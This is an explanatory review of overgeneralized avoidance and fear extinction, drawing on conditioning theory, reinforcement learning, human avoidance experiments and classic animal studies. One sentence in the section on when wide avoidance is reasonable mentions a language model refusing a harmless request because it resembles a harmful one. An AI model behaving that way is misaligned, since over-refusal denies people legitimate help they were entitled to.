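# Overgeneralized avoidance in learning agents and lessons from fear extinction research

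## Learned avoidance, generalization and extinction

Avoidance is any action or inaction that prevents a bad outcome the learner expects. Animals, people and some computer programs learn it from experience, and it usually helps them. In *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, Yamamori and Robinson (2023) describe fear and anxiety as adaptive states that help an organism avoid harm but can severely disrupt daily life when excessive. Avoidance becomes a problem when it extends far beyond the danger, because a learner that stays away from something also stops learning about it.

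Suppose a neighbour's German shepherd bites a woman. The next morning her heart races when she sees the dog, and she crosses the street. Conditioning researchers call the dog a threat cue, or CS+ (CS stands for "conditioned stimulus"), because a bad outcome has followed it. The cat on the same doorstep has never hurt her, so it is a safe cue, or CS-. Crossing the street is active avoidance, which means acting to avert harm. Keeping her hand on her own side of the gate would be passive avoidance, which means averting harm by not acting.

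A week later she crosses the street for a labrador too, hesitates at a spaniel, and walks past a dachshund with only a slight flutter. Her learned response has spread to similar stimuli, which is called generalization. The generalization gradient is the curve that shows how the strength of the response varies with a stimulus's similarity to the original threat cue. In a typical gradient, according to *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues*, the trained cue draws the strongest response, and other stimuli draw weaker responses the more different they seem. *The impact of inherently aversive contexts on visuocortical processing of generalized threat* explains that experimenters measure a gradient by pairing one stimulus with something like a mildly painful electric pulse, then presenting others that share features with it but have never been paired with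 the pulse.

Some generalization is necessary. A woman who feared only that one dog, seen from that one angle, would have learned almost nothing useful. But if she gives up the park and stops visiting friends who own spaniels, she may be losing far more than the danger warrants. Avoidance is overgeneralized when it extends to harmless things and causes losses that their actual risk does not justify.

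Extinction, the decline of a learned response when the cue keeps appearing without the expected outcome, could bring it back down. If she had to walk past the shepherd every day and nothing happened, her heart would gradually settle. Exposure therapy relies on extinction.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The best-known description of how such expectations grow and shrink is a one-line rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In the notation of Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, lightly simplified, it reads:

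ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how strongly the learner expects the outcome when the cue appears, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. The ceiling λ depends on the size of the outcome and is zero when no outcome occurs. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all cues present on the trial. The rates α and β lie between 0 and 1; α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome expected, and V does not change when this error is zero.

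This example applies the rule to a single cue, the dog, over three bites and then three meetings without a bite. The combined rate αβ is 0.5, and λ is 1 for a bite and 0 for no bite.

| Trial | Outcome | Strength before | Prediction error | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bite | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | bite | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | bite | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no bite | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.438 |
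| 5 | no bite | 0.438 | −0.438 | 0.219 |
| 6 | no bite | 0.219 | −0.219 | 0.109 |

The first harmless meeting lowers the strength more than the next two combined, because it is the most surprising. If the woman takes another route to work after the third bite, trial 4 never happens and the strength stays at 0.875.

The rule differed from earlier theories by using the summed prediction of all the cues present. In an experiment by Leon Kamin, rats first received a shock after one stimulus, then the same shock after that stimulus and a new one presented together. They learned very little about the new stimulus, an effect psychologists call blocking. With the numbers above, the old cue already predicts 0.875 of the shock, which leaves an error of 0.125, so the new cue gains about 0.06 instead of 0.5.

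Because the strengths of the cues are summed, a cue's strength can also fall below zero. If the dog bites only when its muzzle is off, the muzzle acquires negative strength, which cancels the dog's positive strength. The learner then expects no bite from the muzzled dog, so the absence of a bite does not reduce its fear of the dog. Something similar can happen when a learner credits its own avoidance response with the absence of harm. Researchers call this effect protection from extinction.

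A stranger prediction is that responding to a cue can weaken even when the outcome it signals is as strong as before. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) describes a test of this by Lattal and Nakajima. Rats first learned that a light and two sounds each signalled food when presented alone. The experimenters then presented the light together with one of the sounds and delivered the same single pellet as before. If each cue has a full strength of 1, the pair predicts 2, but the pellet supports only 1, so the error is −1 and both cues should lose strength. Responding to that sound did fall sharply, while the other sound kept most of its effect. This result is hard to explain without something like an error term.

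The rule has no built-in measure of similarity, but it produces generalization if each animal is treated as a set of features. For example, if the shepherd has the features "dog" and "large", and its bites have raised the value of each to 0.5, a dachshund shares only "dog" and so evokes half the fear. If the woman then meets harmless dachshunds while the shepherd keeps biting her, the value of "dog" falls toward 0 and the value of "large" rises toward 1. This is discrimination training, which teaches a learner to respond differently to a dangerous case and a similar harmless one. It requires encounters with both, so if she avoids dachshunds, she cannot learn which feature predicts bites.

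Rescorla himself calls the rule oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways", though still a serviceable rough description. One problem is how it treats extinction. By trial 6 the strength is almost back to zero, as if the bites had never happened, but real extinction does not erase learning this way. In one of Rescorla's experiments, rats learned to expect food after a stimulus, then received the stimulus without food for 28 days, until they responded to it no more than to a stimulus that had never signalled anything. Yet when the experimenters added the extinguished stimulus to a third, moderately trained one, responding rose a great deal, while adding the never-trained stimulus had no such effect. Much of the original learning had survived. This is part of why an extinguished response can return when the setting changes (renewal). The rule's fixed learning rate is another simplification.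 Yamamori and Robinson report that models whose rate rises after surprising outcomes usually fit human behaviour better.

### From expecting to choosing

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes what a learner expects. To model how the learner acts on those expectations, researchers in psychology and machine learning use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In each state (a position in a maze, for example), the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is negative when something bad happens. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a value is its estimate of the future reward that a state or an action leads to.

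In the simplest case the agent updates the value Q of the action it has just taken like this:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward − old Q)

This is again the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a single cue, and Yamamori and Robinson use it for both active and passive avoidance. In tasks with several steps, the value of a state also includes what the agent expects to follow it. A corridor that leads to a trap therefore gets a low value even though nothing bad happens in the corridor, so avoidance can spread this way as well as through resemblance.

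The agent has to decide how often to act on its current estimates and how often to explore by trying actions that look worse, in case they are not. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017), in *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, describe a common setting that controls this balance, called the "temperature". At a high temperature the agent keeps sampling new or low-valued actions, while at a low temperature it is "greedy" and repeats whatever has worked. They hypothesize that people with anxiety disorders are more likely than others to repeat an action that once spared them something unpleasant, which would appear in a fitted model as a lower temperature.

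### How avoidance hides its own evidence

In the table above, the woman had no choice about the meetings. A learner that does have a choice can avoid an option and so stop learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the result the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat. As *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* retells the story, the cat jumps on a hot stove once and after that will not jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March argue that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. A person or firm can therefore seem timid by temperament when the timidity comes from how it collects experience.

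Suppose an agent can choose between an option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays +2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The risky option is better on average, with a mean of 1.8 − 1 = +0.8. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for it, tries it, and learns at a rate of 0.5. If the first result is −10, the estimate drops to −5. An agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will then choose the 0 every time, even though two more tries of the risky option would have an 81 percent chance of both paying +2, which would raise the estimate to −1.5 and then to 0.25.

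The greedy agent quits at its first bad result, whenever that comes, because at this learning rate its estimate can never rise above 2, and a single −10 lowers an estimate of 2 to −4. Within twenty tries, 88 percent of such agents will have quit. This is partly due to the high learning rate. An agent that keeps a plain average of its results can get a −10 after six good ones and still have an estimate of about +0.29, so the losses that make it quit are mostly early ones.

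The mirror image is an option that pays −2 nine times in ten and +10 once in ten, with a mean of −0.8. If the first result is +10, the agent's estimate becomes 5. It chooses the option again, gets −2 twice, which lowers the estimate to 1.5 and then −0.25, and stops choosing it. The agent loses 4 points by overrating this bad option, but when it underrates the good one, it forgoes an average of 0.8 points per choice for as long as it goes on choosing.

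This can happen even if the learner does not avoid the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples less after a poor start. The option's payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner looks at two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. Its expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of such learners end up below zero, even though they only average their results. The bias arises because ten further results shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one further result shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Noisier payoffs increase the bias, which is −0.705 at a standard deviation of 5.

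A Bayesian learner, which gives small samples less weight, avoids this bias on average. But Denrell proves that most such learners still finish with a belief below the prior mean when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples. The bias fades as samples grow, so it matters most for learners that stop early.

More exploration helps, because an agent that sometimes picks at random will eventually retry an option it has been avoiding, though it will also retry options that really are harmful. Response prevention also helps, because blocking the avoidance response makes the learner meet the cue, so it can find out that the cue is harmless. According to Denrell and March, the bias also shrinks when learners adapt more slowly or less precisely, or remember less reliably, but such learners take longer to give up options that really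 are poor.

### When wide avoidance is reasonable

Whether avoidance is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm and how much is lost by avoiding it. Suppose the harm causes a loss of 100 and each avoidance causes a loss of 5. Avoidance is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 5 percent, because the expected loss from harm exceeds 5.

This makes quite broad avoidance rational. If an agent encounters twenty unfamiliar dogs, each with a 10 percent chance of biting, avoiding them all means a loss of 100, while meeting them all means an average loss of 200. Avoiding them is the right policy, even though about eighteen of the twenty detours will be needless. If the risk is only 2 percent, meeting the dogs means an average loss of 40, so the same twenty detours lose 60 more than meeting the dogs would. The breadth of avoidance therefore cannot show on its own that anything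 has gone wrong. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* makes the general point that lowering the threshold for reacting to threats helps survival, but lowering it too far leads to avoidance with large losses.

The right threshold is difficult to find in people. Raymond and colleagues point out that no objective rules determine when an anxious state is appropriate, because it depends on what a person has learned about the dangers around them. A researcher who calls a patient's avoidance excessive is usually estimating the risk. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the losses from needless avoidance and from failing to avoid a threat, and can therefore check directly whether avoidance is excessive.

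The 5 percent threshold is also calculated as if each meeting were the last. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain breed always bites and a 90 percent chance that it never does, and she expects to meet it twenty times. If she avoids it every time, her total loss is 100. If she approaches it once, her expected loss from that meeting is 10. If it bites, she avoids it the other nineteen times and loses another 95, which adds 9.5 to the expected loss and brings the total to 19.5. Approaching once is therefore much better than always avoiding the breed, even though the 10 percent chance of a bite is above the threshold for a single meeting.

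That calculation assumes that a single encounter shows whether something is dangerous. If harm occurs at random in only a few percent of encounters, one harmless encounter is weak evidence of safety. And if the harm kills an animal or wrecks a robot, there may be no later encounters in which to use the knowledge.

The same trade-off applies to a patient who no longer takes the bus, a robot that will not go near the table it is supposed to clear, and a language model that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal). Making any of them less cautious across the board would be fairly easy, but it would remove some real protection. It is harder to determine what lets a learner drop unnecessary avoidance while keeping the avoidance it needs.

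## How avoidance spreads to harmless stimuli in people

The bitten woman may cross the street to avoid a labrador because she mistakes it for the shepherd from a distance, or because she recognizes it as a labrador and expects it to bite anyway. She crosses in both cases, so watching her doesn't show which explanation is right. Anyone who wants to narrow her avoidance needs to know, because sharper perception would correct the mistake but not the expectation.

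Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, built an experiment that can separate the two. Participants saw one flower-like shape at a time. The shapes differed only in spikiness, which the experimenters set with a number, ρ, from 0 to 1. The shapes at 0.25 and 0.75 were threat cues, followed by a painful electric shock 80 percent of the time if the participant did nothing. A shape between them was the safe cue. Pressing an "escape" button cancelled the shock on any trial, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block. Twenty-six volunteers did this in a brain scanner, and 482 people did an online version in which they lost 10 cents from a $6 stake instead of receiving a shock.

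A press is therefore as bad as a fifth of a shock, and ignoring a threat cue leads to 0.8 shocks on average, so pressing is the better choice when the chance that the shape is a threat cue exceeds 25 percent.

The main shapes of interest were four test shapes, one on either side of each threat cue, that never led to a shock. To place them, the experimenters first measured how well each scanner participant could tell similar shapes apart. They showed two shapes four seconds apart, asked whether they were the same, and punished errors with shocks, so that people judged from memory and under threat, as in the main task. They then placed each person's test shapes at the distance where that person could tell them from the threat cue 75 percent of the time, which averaged 0.071 in ρ. The online participants all saw the same test shapes, 0.065 from the threat cue, a distance taken from a pilot group.

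In the scanner, people pressed for roughly 82 percent of threat cues, 22 percent of test shapes and 4 percent of safe cues. These rates are consistent with generalization, but confusion between the test shapes and the threat cue would produce almost the same numbers on its own. Someone who mistakes a test shape for the threat cue a quarter of the time, and otherwise treats it like the safe cue, will press for about 24 percent of test shapes.

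### Confusion or spread of value

Norbury and colleagues fitted three learning models to each person's trial-by-trial choices, which carry more information than the average. For each shape, all three models keep a value V for not pressing, which is 0 if the person expects no shock and −1 if the person is sure of one. After a trial without a press, V moves toward the outcome much as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate that rises after surprises. After a press, V doesn't change, because the person hasn't learned what would have happened without the press.

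The confusion-only model treats every shape separately and then blends neighbours, because people mistake a test shape for its threat cue a quarter of the time:

V(test shape) = 0.75 × its own value + 0.25 × the threat cue's value

If the test shape's own value is 0 and the threat cue's is −0.8, the blended value is −0.2, which equals the penalty for a press.

The one-width model keeps this blending and adds a spread of value. Each outcome now changes the values of all the shapes, including those that are not on the screen. A shape at distance d from the one on the screen changes by a fraction G of what that one does:

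G = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with width σ. The two-width model is the same except that it uses one width, σA, for shocks and losses and another, σN, for trials where nothing bad happens.

The two-width model described both groups best. The probability that it fits more people in the population best than any other model was 0.82 based on the scanner group and almost 1 based on the online group, so the scanner data alone do not rule out a simpler account. The model reproduced about 87 percent of individual choices in the scanner and 85 percent online. In the brain scans, activity in the anterior insula and parts of the striatum tracked how much the spread of value raised the expectation of shock beyond the effect of confusing the stimuli.

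The table gives the average fitted widths and the shares that follow from them.

| Group | Outcome | Fitted width | Share reaching the neighbouring test shape | Share reaching the other threat cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | shock | 0.752 | 99.6% | 80% |
| Scanner | no shock | 0.028 | 4% | 0% |
| Online | loss | 0.695 | 99.6% | 77% |
| Online | no loss | 0.057 | 52% | 0% |

This example shows where the first row comes from. A threat cue has a value of −0.4, and the learning rate is 0.5. A shock produces an error of −0.6 and lowers the cue's value by 0.3. For a test shape 0.071 away, the exponent with the wide width is 0.071² / (2 × 0.752²) = 0.0045, which gives G = 0.996. The test shape's value therefore falls by 0.299, even though the shape did not appear. If the threat cue, now at −0.7, appears again without a shock, its value rises by 0.35. With the narrow width, the exponent is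 0.071² / (2 × 0.028²) = 3.2 and G is 0.04, so the test shape's value rises by 0.014.

People can properly learn that a test shape is safe only by seeing that shape appear without harm. Each test shape appeared only ten times in the session, and an appearance helps only if the person does not press to avoid harm.

The width for shocks is so large that "gradient" is a slightly odd word for the effect. A shock after the shape at 0.25 lowers the value of the shape at 0.75 by 80 percent as much as it lowers the value of the first shape, and it lowers the values of the shapes between them by more. The model describes something closer to a general wariness of flower shapes, which people then correct for each shape they have direct evidence is safe. They get plenty of that evidence for the safe cue, because it appears ten times in every block and people rarely press when they see it.

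### Peak shift

Another sign that value spreads is peak shift, in which the strongest response is not to the threat cue itself but to a similar stimulus that is further from the safe cue. The usual explanation is that fear spreads from the threat cue, safety spreads from the safe cue, and the response reflects the difference between the two.

As an invented example, suppose the threat cue produces a fear of 1, a safe cue 0.15 away subtracts 0.6, and both effects fall off along a bell curve of width 0.15. The net fear is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 at the threat cue and 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 at a shape 0.07 closer to the safe cue. At a shape 0.07 further from the safe cue, it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so a shape that has never been paired with harm is more frightening than the threat cue. In the same way, if the woman knows that the spaniel next door is harmless, a wolfhound may frighten her more than the shepherd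 that bit her.

Norbury and colleagues put their safe cue nearer to one threat cue than to the other to look for this lopsidedness, and they found it in people's presses. The confusion-only model cannot produce it, because it gives each neighbour of a threat cue 25 percent of that cue's value, whichever side the neighbour is on.

### Why people pressed so much more online

The online participants pressed for 63 percent of test shapes, compared with 22 percent in the scanner group, and for about 28 percent of safe cues, compared with 4 percent. The two groups responded to the threat cues almost identically. The fitted widths do not explain the extra pressing online, because bad outcomes spread slightly less there than in the scanner and good outcomes spread more.

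The severity of the outcome doesn't look like the reason either. Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) taught volunteers to fear a tone by following it with either a mild or an intense aversive stimulus. Both groups learned equally well, but the skin conductance response spread to a wider range of new tones after the intense stimulus. If avoidance follows the same pattern, it should spread further after painful shocks than after 10-cent losses.

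Norbury and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why online participants pressed more often for the test shapes. They may have sat far from the screen or shrunk the window, making the shapes harder to distinguish than planned. They may have paid less attention. The prospect of losing money may also have made them readier to press. The fitted model gives some support to this third explanation, since a person is as likely as not to press once the expected harm reaches 0.62 of a shock in the scanner but only 0.52 of a loss online. Both groups were still more reluctant to press than the 0.2 penalty for pressing would justify. Inattention probably contributed too, but random presses should raise the rates for safe and test shapes about equally, and the online rate was 41 points higher for test shapes and 24 points higher for safe cues. Poor viewing conditions fit that difference better. The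 experimenters also excluded 62 online participants who had pressed for fewer than half of the threat cues, which removed some of the least avoidant people from the average.

If viewing conditions are the explanation, they create a problem for the modelling, because all three models fix the rate of confusion at 25 percent. If online participants confused the shapes more often than that, the fitting procedure may have treated some of their confusion as spread of value. This matters because the statistical evidence for the two-width model is strongest in the online group. The experimenters had measured how well the scanner group could tell these shapes apart, and that group produced similar widths for bad outcomes, which is some reassurance.

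### From fear to costly avoidance

After the task, people who had pressed more for the test shapes rated them as more likely to bring a shock or a loss. Expecting harm may have made them press, or pressing may have kept them from learning that the shapes were harmless.

*Maladaptive behavioral consequences of conditioned fear-generalization* (van Meurs, Wiggert and colleagues, 2014) introduced a computer game that separates fear from avoidance more clearly. The participant is a farmer who walks between a tool shed and a garden to plant and harvest crops. The short road guarantees a harvest but can bring an electric shock. The long road is always safe, but 75% of the time wild birds eat the crop before the farmer arrives. A ring on the screen signals the danger. For half of the participants, the largest of eight rings was the threat cue and the smallest was the safe cue. For the other half,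 these were reversed. The six rings in between never came with a shock.

On some trials the farmer took the short road automatically, and the experimenters measured fear by asking participants how risky the trip seemed and recording how hard they blinked at a sudden burst of noise. On other trials the participant chose the road. Avoiding the threat ring made sense, but avoiding the in-between rings only lost crops. Each participant faced 18 choices with the in-between rings, so someone who took the long road on half of them would lose almost seven harvests on average.

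The experimenters recruited 50 healthy students and had usable data from 44. People whose fear spread further along the ring sizes also took the long road more often for harmless rings. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, report that avoidance formed its own gradient, highest for the threat ring and lowest for the safe ring and an unrelated triangle.

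Clinical theories of overgeneralization depend on this link, although the evidence here is a correlation within a single session. Ball and Gunaydin (2022), in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, distinguish between avoidance caused by overestimating a threat and a general tendency to avoid, even in people who see the threat as no greater than others do. The correlation in the farmer game suggests that overestimating the threat accounts for at least part of the needless avoidance.

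The game differs from ordinary life in two ways that probably matter. Crops earned participants only the satisfaction of playing well and a small graphic with sparkles, so they lost little by being cautious. The farmer also sometimes took the short road regardless of what participants chose, so even the most avoidant kept seeing that the in-between rings were harmless, whereas a person who has stopped going to the park gets no such automatic trials.

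People can also learn avoidance from instructions or by watching someone else. Cameron and colleagues first taught 54 people by direct experience which circle led to a shock. They then told one group how to cancel the shock with a mouse click and showed the other a four-minute film of a man doing it. Both groups later avoided circles of intermediate size, with similar gradients. *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* notes that fear also spreads to new things in the same category as the threat cue, so a single scale of appearance, such as spikiness or size, captures only part of what happens outside the laboratory.

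### Whether avoiding blurs the memory of the threat

People who stop looking at what they fear may remember it less clearly, and may more easily mistake harmless things for it. Brain scans by Norbury and colleagues may show a related process. In some participants, activity patterns in the primary visual cortex for test shapes and threat cues grew more alike during the task. These participants tended to press more for test shapes and to be worse at telling the shapes apart the next day.

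Vandael, Zaman and Vervliet (2025), in *The Effect of Avoidance Behavior on Generalization of Threat-Expectancy*, tested the idea directly with 46 people. Participants learned that one geometric figure signalled a desk lamp glowing in one shade of orange, followed by an unpleasant electric pulse, and that another figure signalled a different shade and no pulse. In the next phase, half the participants could click a button when the warning figure appeared, which cancelled both the lamp and the pulse. They clicked every time, so they did not see the threat colour again during its ten trials. The others could not avoid it, but they saw the colour with a checkmark signalling that no pulse would follow. Then everyone saw the old colours mixed with five new ones, without the button or the checkmark.

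Overall, the avoiders expected the pulse from about the same range of colours as the other group. But they recognized only 51 percent of the new colours as new, against 64 percent in the other group, and were more likely to identify a colour as the threat colour. They expected the pulse more strongly than the other group when they identified a colour as the threat colour, and less strongly when they judged it to be new. These two differences had opposite effects on the average, which would explain why the overall gradients matched.

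It is unclear how much of this is due to avoiding, because the avoiders both performed an action and saw the threat colour ten fewer times, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. When participants later tried to reproduce the original colours with a slider, the avoiders were also less accurate about the safe colour, which faded memory of the threat does not explain, since both groups had seen the safe colour equally often. The experiment also produced no peak shift, possibly because the outermost colours were a plain yellow and a plain red, which people did not see as more extreme shades of orange.

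### Training people to tell things apart

If people avoid harmless stimuli partly because they confuse them with dangerous ones, practice in telling the two apart should reduce this avoidance. Therapists already use a version of this practice to treat post-traumatic stress. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* (Lommen, Duta and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who had survived a head-on crash at night and had intrusive memories when he saw bright lights against a dark background. In therapy he looked at such lights and concentrated on how they differed from the headlights he remembered.

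Eighty healthy people took part in a test of this principle, and 78 finished. In each of 30 trials, the training group saw two figures in quick succession, judged whether they differed in shape, in colour or not at all, and heard a sound that signalled whether the answer was right. The control group saw the same figures one at a time and picked a word related to each. Everyone then learned that triangles at one end of a scale from white to black led to a mild shock and those at the other end did not. Six greys lay in between, and participants could press the space bar to prevent a possible shock.

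The trained group was less likely to avoid the greys that resembled the safe triangles. The evidence is weak because the difference between the groups' curves (0.13, with a standard error of 0.07) only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The experimenters also did not measure avoidance before the training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The study did not test whether trained participants would still avoid the real threat, because the experimenters switched off the space bar whenever a threat triangle appeared. If the bar had worked, they would have had to either shock people who did not press it, so that some received more shocks than others, or withhold the shocks and let the fear begin to extinguish. Trained participants were as good as the others at learning which triangles led to a shock.

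The two groups gave similar ratings of how likely a shock was for the greys, which would be unexpected if training had narrowed fear by sharpening perception. Lommen and colleagues suggest that each grey appeared too few times for expectations to change. Another possibility is that training made people more willing to wait and see, in which case they might have avoided the real threat less too. Pressing the space bar also carried no penalty, so pressing it for an ambiguous grey was hardly a mistake. *Reducing Generalization of Conditioned Fear* (Herzog, Andreatta and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on discrimination training, reports a benefit from using fear-relevant material and giving feedback.

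### Whether the laboratory measures predict distress

Norbury and colleagues found some connection between avoidance in experiments and symptoms of anxiety, though avoiding a spiky flower or a grey triangle may have little to do with the avoidance that disrupts people's lives. Among their online participants, the spread of bad outcomes, σA, was about 11 percent wider for each standard deviation of trait anxiety, the lasting tendency to be anxious. The figure was almost the same for a score that combined anxiety with intrusive thoughts and checking. The spread of good outcomes, σN, had no detectable relation to any symptom, so more anxious participants seemed to extend bad outcomes further without extending good ones less.

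The effect is small. By the formula, when σA is 11 percent wider, a shape 0.5 away receives 81 percent of a loss instead of 77 percent. Apathy had a larger association in the opposite direction, with the width 23 percent narrower for each standard deviation increase in apathy. This association had not been reported before.

Carpentier, Hermans and Scheveneels (2024), in *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning*, tested whether students' responses in conditioning tasks predicted their later distress. They enrolled 655 first-year psychology students, gave them online tasks with circles and unpleasant pictures in October, and asked about their distress in February and March. After exclusions, the analyses of extinction, avoidance and generalization each included roughly 465 to 520 students. How far a student's expectation of harm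 spread to new circles did not predict later anxiety, stress or depression. An earlier study by Lenaert and colleagues, with a very similar design, had found that it did predict anxiety.

Other measures predicted later symptoms somewhat better. Students who expected harm from the safe cue later reported more stress and depression, though not more anxiety. Avoiding the threat cue when doing so carried no penalty predicted anxiety on one questionnaire at one follow-up (p = 0.046), but this is weak evidence because the study ran many tests without correcting for their number. Among 216 students who had failed exams, those whose distress persisted had avoided the safe cue more often in October than those who recovered. This may be the most relevant result, since avoiding the safe cue is the study's closest measure of overgeneralized avoidance, but it accounted for only about 3 percent of the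 variation.

The tasks may be too noisy to rank people by how much they generalize. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, compared five ways of scoring generalization and correlated people's scores in the first half of a test with their scores in the second. The correlations were mostly between 0.25 and 0.5 for ratings of how arousing each stimulus felt, and some were close to zero for skin conductance. Such noise makes real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between generalization and anxiety is 0.3, the laboratory measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18.

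Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. Stegmann and colleagues found no systematic relation between generalization and anxiety in either of the two samples they used, one of which contained 1,175 healthy people, enough to clearly detect a correlation of 0.18. The true relation among healthy people is probably weak. A person's average response to all the stimuli predicted their anxiety better than the shape of their gradient did, but still poorly.

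Comparisons between patients and healthy people give more support. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a protocol for a longitudinal study, cites meta-analyses by Cooper and colleagues and by Fraunfelter and colleagues that found a modest but consistent increase in generalization among anxiety patients. Results vary by disorder. According to the review of earlier findings in *Are Fear Learning Processes Altered in Obsessive‐Compulsive Disorder*, researchers have found overgeneralization in panic disorder, have mixed results in generalized anxiety disorder, and have not found it in specific phobia. In social anxiety, it appeared for socially relevant stimuli, but only on some measures.

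The patient studies and the student studies could both be right. An anxiety disorder might widen generalization after it begins, so patients would differ from healthy people even though generalization gradients in healthy students had no predictive value. Or perhaps only extreme generalization is harmful, and it is rare in student samples. Comparing patients with healthy people at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of the earlier work also measured reactions to a threat that people could not avoid, as Norbury and colleagues point out.

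## Why avoidance outlasts the danger in dogs, mice and people

Most of the generalization experiments lasted a single session, which is too short to show whether needless avoidance wears off. Avoidance can persist even though the feared outcome repeatedly fails to occur. In the early 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to avoid a shock. With Leon Kamin, they then tried several ways of getting the dogs to stop, but most of the dogs continued.

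### Dogs that kept jumping

The experimenters put dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier that a dog can jump. A signal came on about ten seconds before a strong electric shock. A dog could escape the shock by jumping after it began, or avoid it by jumping at the signal. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, recalls that many dogs needed only 5 to 15 training trials to begin avoiding the shock reliably. In another laboratory, dogs that had to lift a forepaw to avoid a shock needed roughly 200 to 600 trials. Solomon thinks the kind of movement explains the difference, since lifting the paw was close to a reflex and jumping was a deliberate act. Jumping also took longer to extinguish than lifting the paw.

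Solomon, Kamin and Wynne then switched off the shock but kept presenting the signal. The dogs continued to jump for all 200 trials without any change, according to Melzack's *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (1954).

Up to this point, the dogs' persistence is not obviously a mistake. Jumping takes little effort and the shock was severe, so jumping is worthwhile even if the chance of a shock is small. Their behavior in the next stage is harder to defend. The experimenters began to shock the dogs for three seconds whenever they jumped at the signal, and never otherwise, so a dog could stay safe by standing still. In a review of research on punishment, Church (1963) reports that of seven dogs with 200 earlier shock-free trials, one stopped jumping within 100 punished trials. Of six dogs with only 10 shock-free trials, two stopped. The dogs that kept jumping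 did so faster and more vigorously than before, and their cries beforehand suggested that they knew the shock was coming.

Thirteen dogs is a small sample, and punishment worked better in a later experiment by Brush with 50 dogs. It stopped the jumping in 73 percent of the dogs that had had 10 shock-free trials, but in only 36 percent of those that had had 200. Long practice at needless jumping seems to have made it harder to stop.

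Rats can behave the same way. Whiteis trained 12 of them to run down an alley to avoid a shock, then shocked six of them only if they ran and stopped shocking the other six. By trial 80, the unpunished rats took 28 seconds on average to run, while the punished rats took one second. Four of the six punished rats were still running after 250 trials.

Punishment doesn't always backfire like this. Church lists three other studies in which punished rats stopped avoiding sooner than unpunished ones, and one in which punishment made no difference. Monkeys and dogs that could respond at any time, without waiting for a signal, typically responded more often when punishment began, but then stopped responding.

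Avoidance that consists of doing nothing can be just as persistent. Lichtenstein taught ten dogs to eat pellets while standing in a restraining frame, then shocked them as they ate. They stopped eating there after an average of 1.7 shocks and ate nothing in the frame over the next three days, although he offered food 20 times a day. He shocked three other dogs when the food appeared, before they started to eat, and they did not develop this inhibition. Solomon describes puppies in his laboratory that were swatted with a newspaper when they ate horsemeat, and learned to eat pellets and leave the horsemeat alone. When horsemeat was the only food, they would starve. He calls these observations preliminary, but they show how much an animal may lose by avoiding something that has become harmless.

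Familiarity with the harm can weaken this kind of avoidance. Baron and Antonitis gave mice 18 trials of shock in one apparatus, which reduced how much punishing shocks in a second apparatus suppressed their lever pressing. Rats also tolerated a strong shock better when the experimenter had built up to it gradually, but not when the gradual shocks had been given in a different apparatus.

### Relief from fear or expectation of safety

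Melzack points out that, according to the learning theories of the time, a burnt child should need an occasional fresh burn to keep avoiding fire. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer explained why avoidance can last without this, in what is now known as two-factor theory. The first factor is Pavlovian learning. The animal learns to fear the signal because it comes before the shock. The second factor is reward. Jumping takes the animal away from the signal, which reduces its fear, and the relief strengthens the jump. On this theory, the animal doesn't need more shocks to keep jumping because relief rewards each jump.

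The theory also covers avoidance by doing nothing. If a rat is shocked for pressing a lever, the sight and feel of the lever become frightening, and whatever the rat does instead of pressing brings relief.

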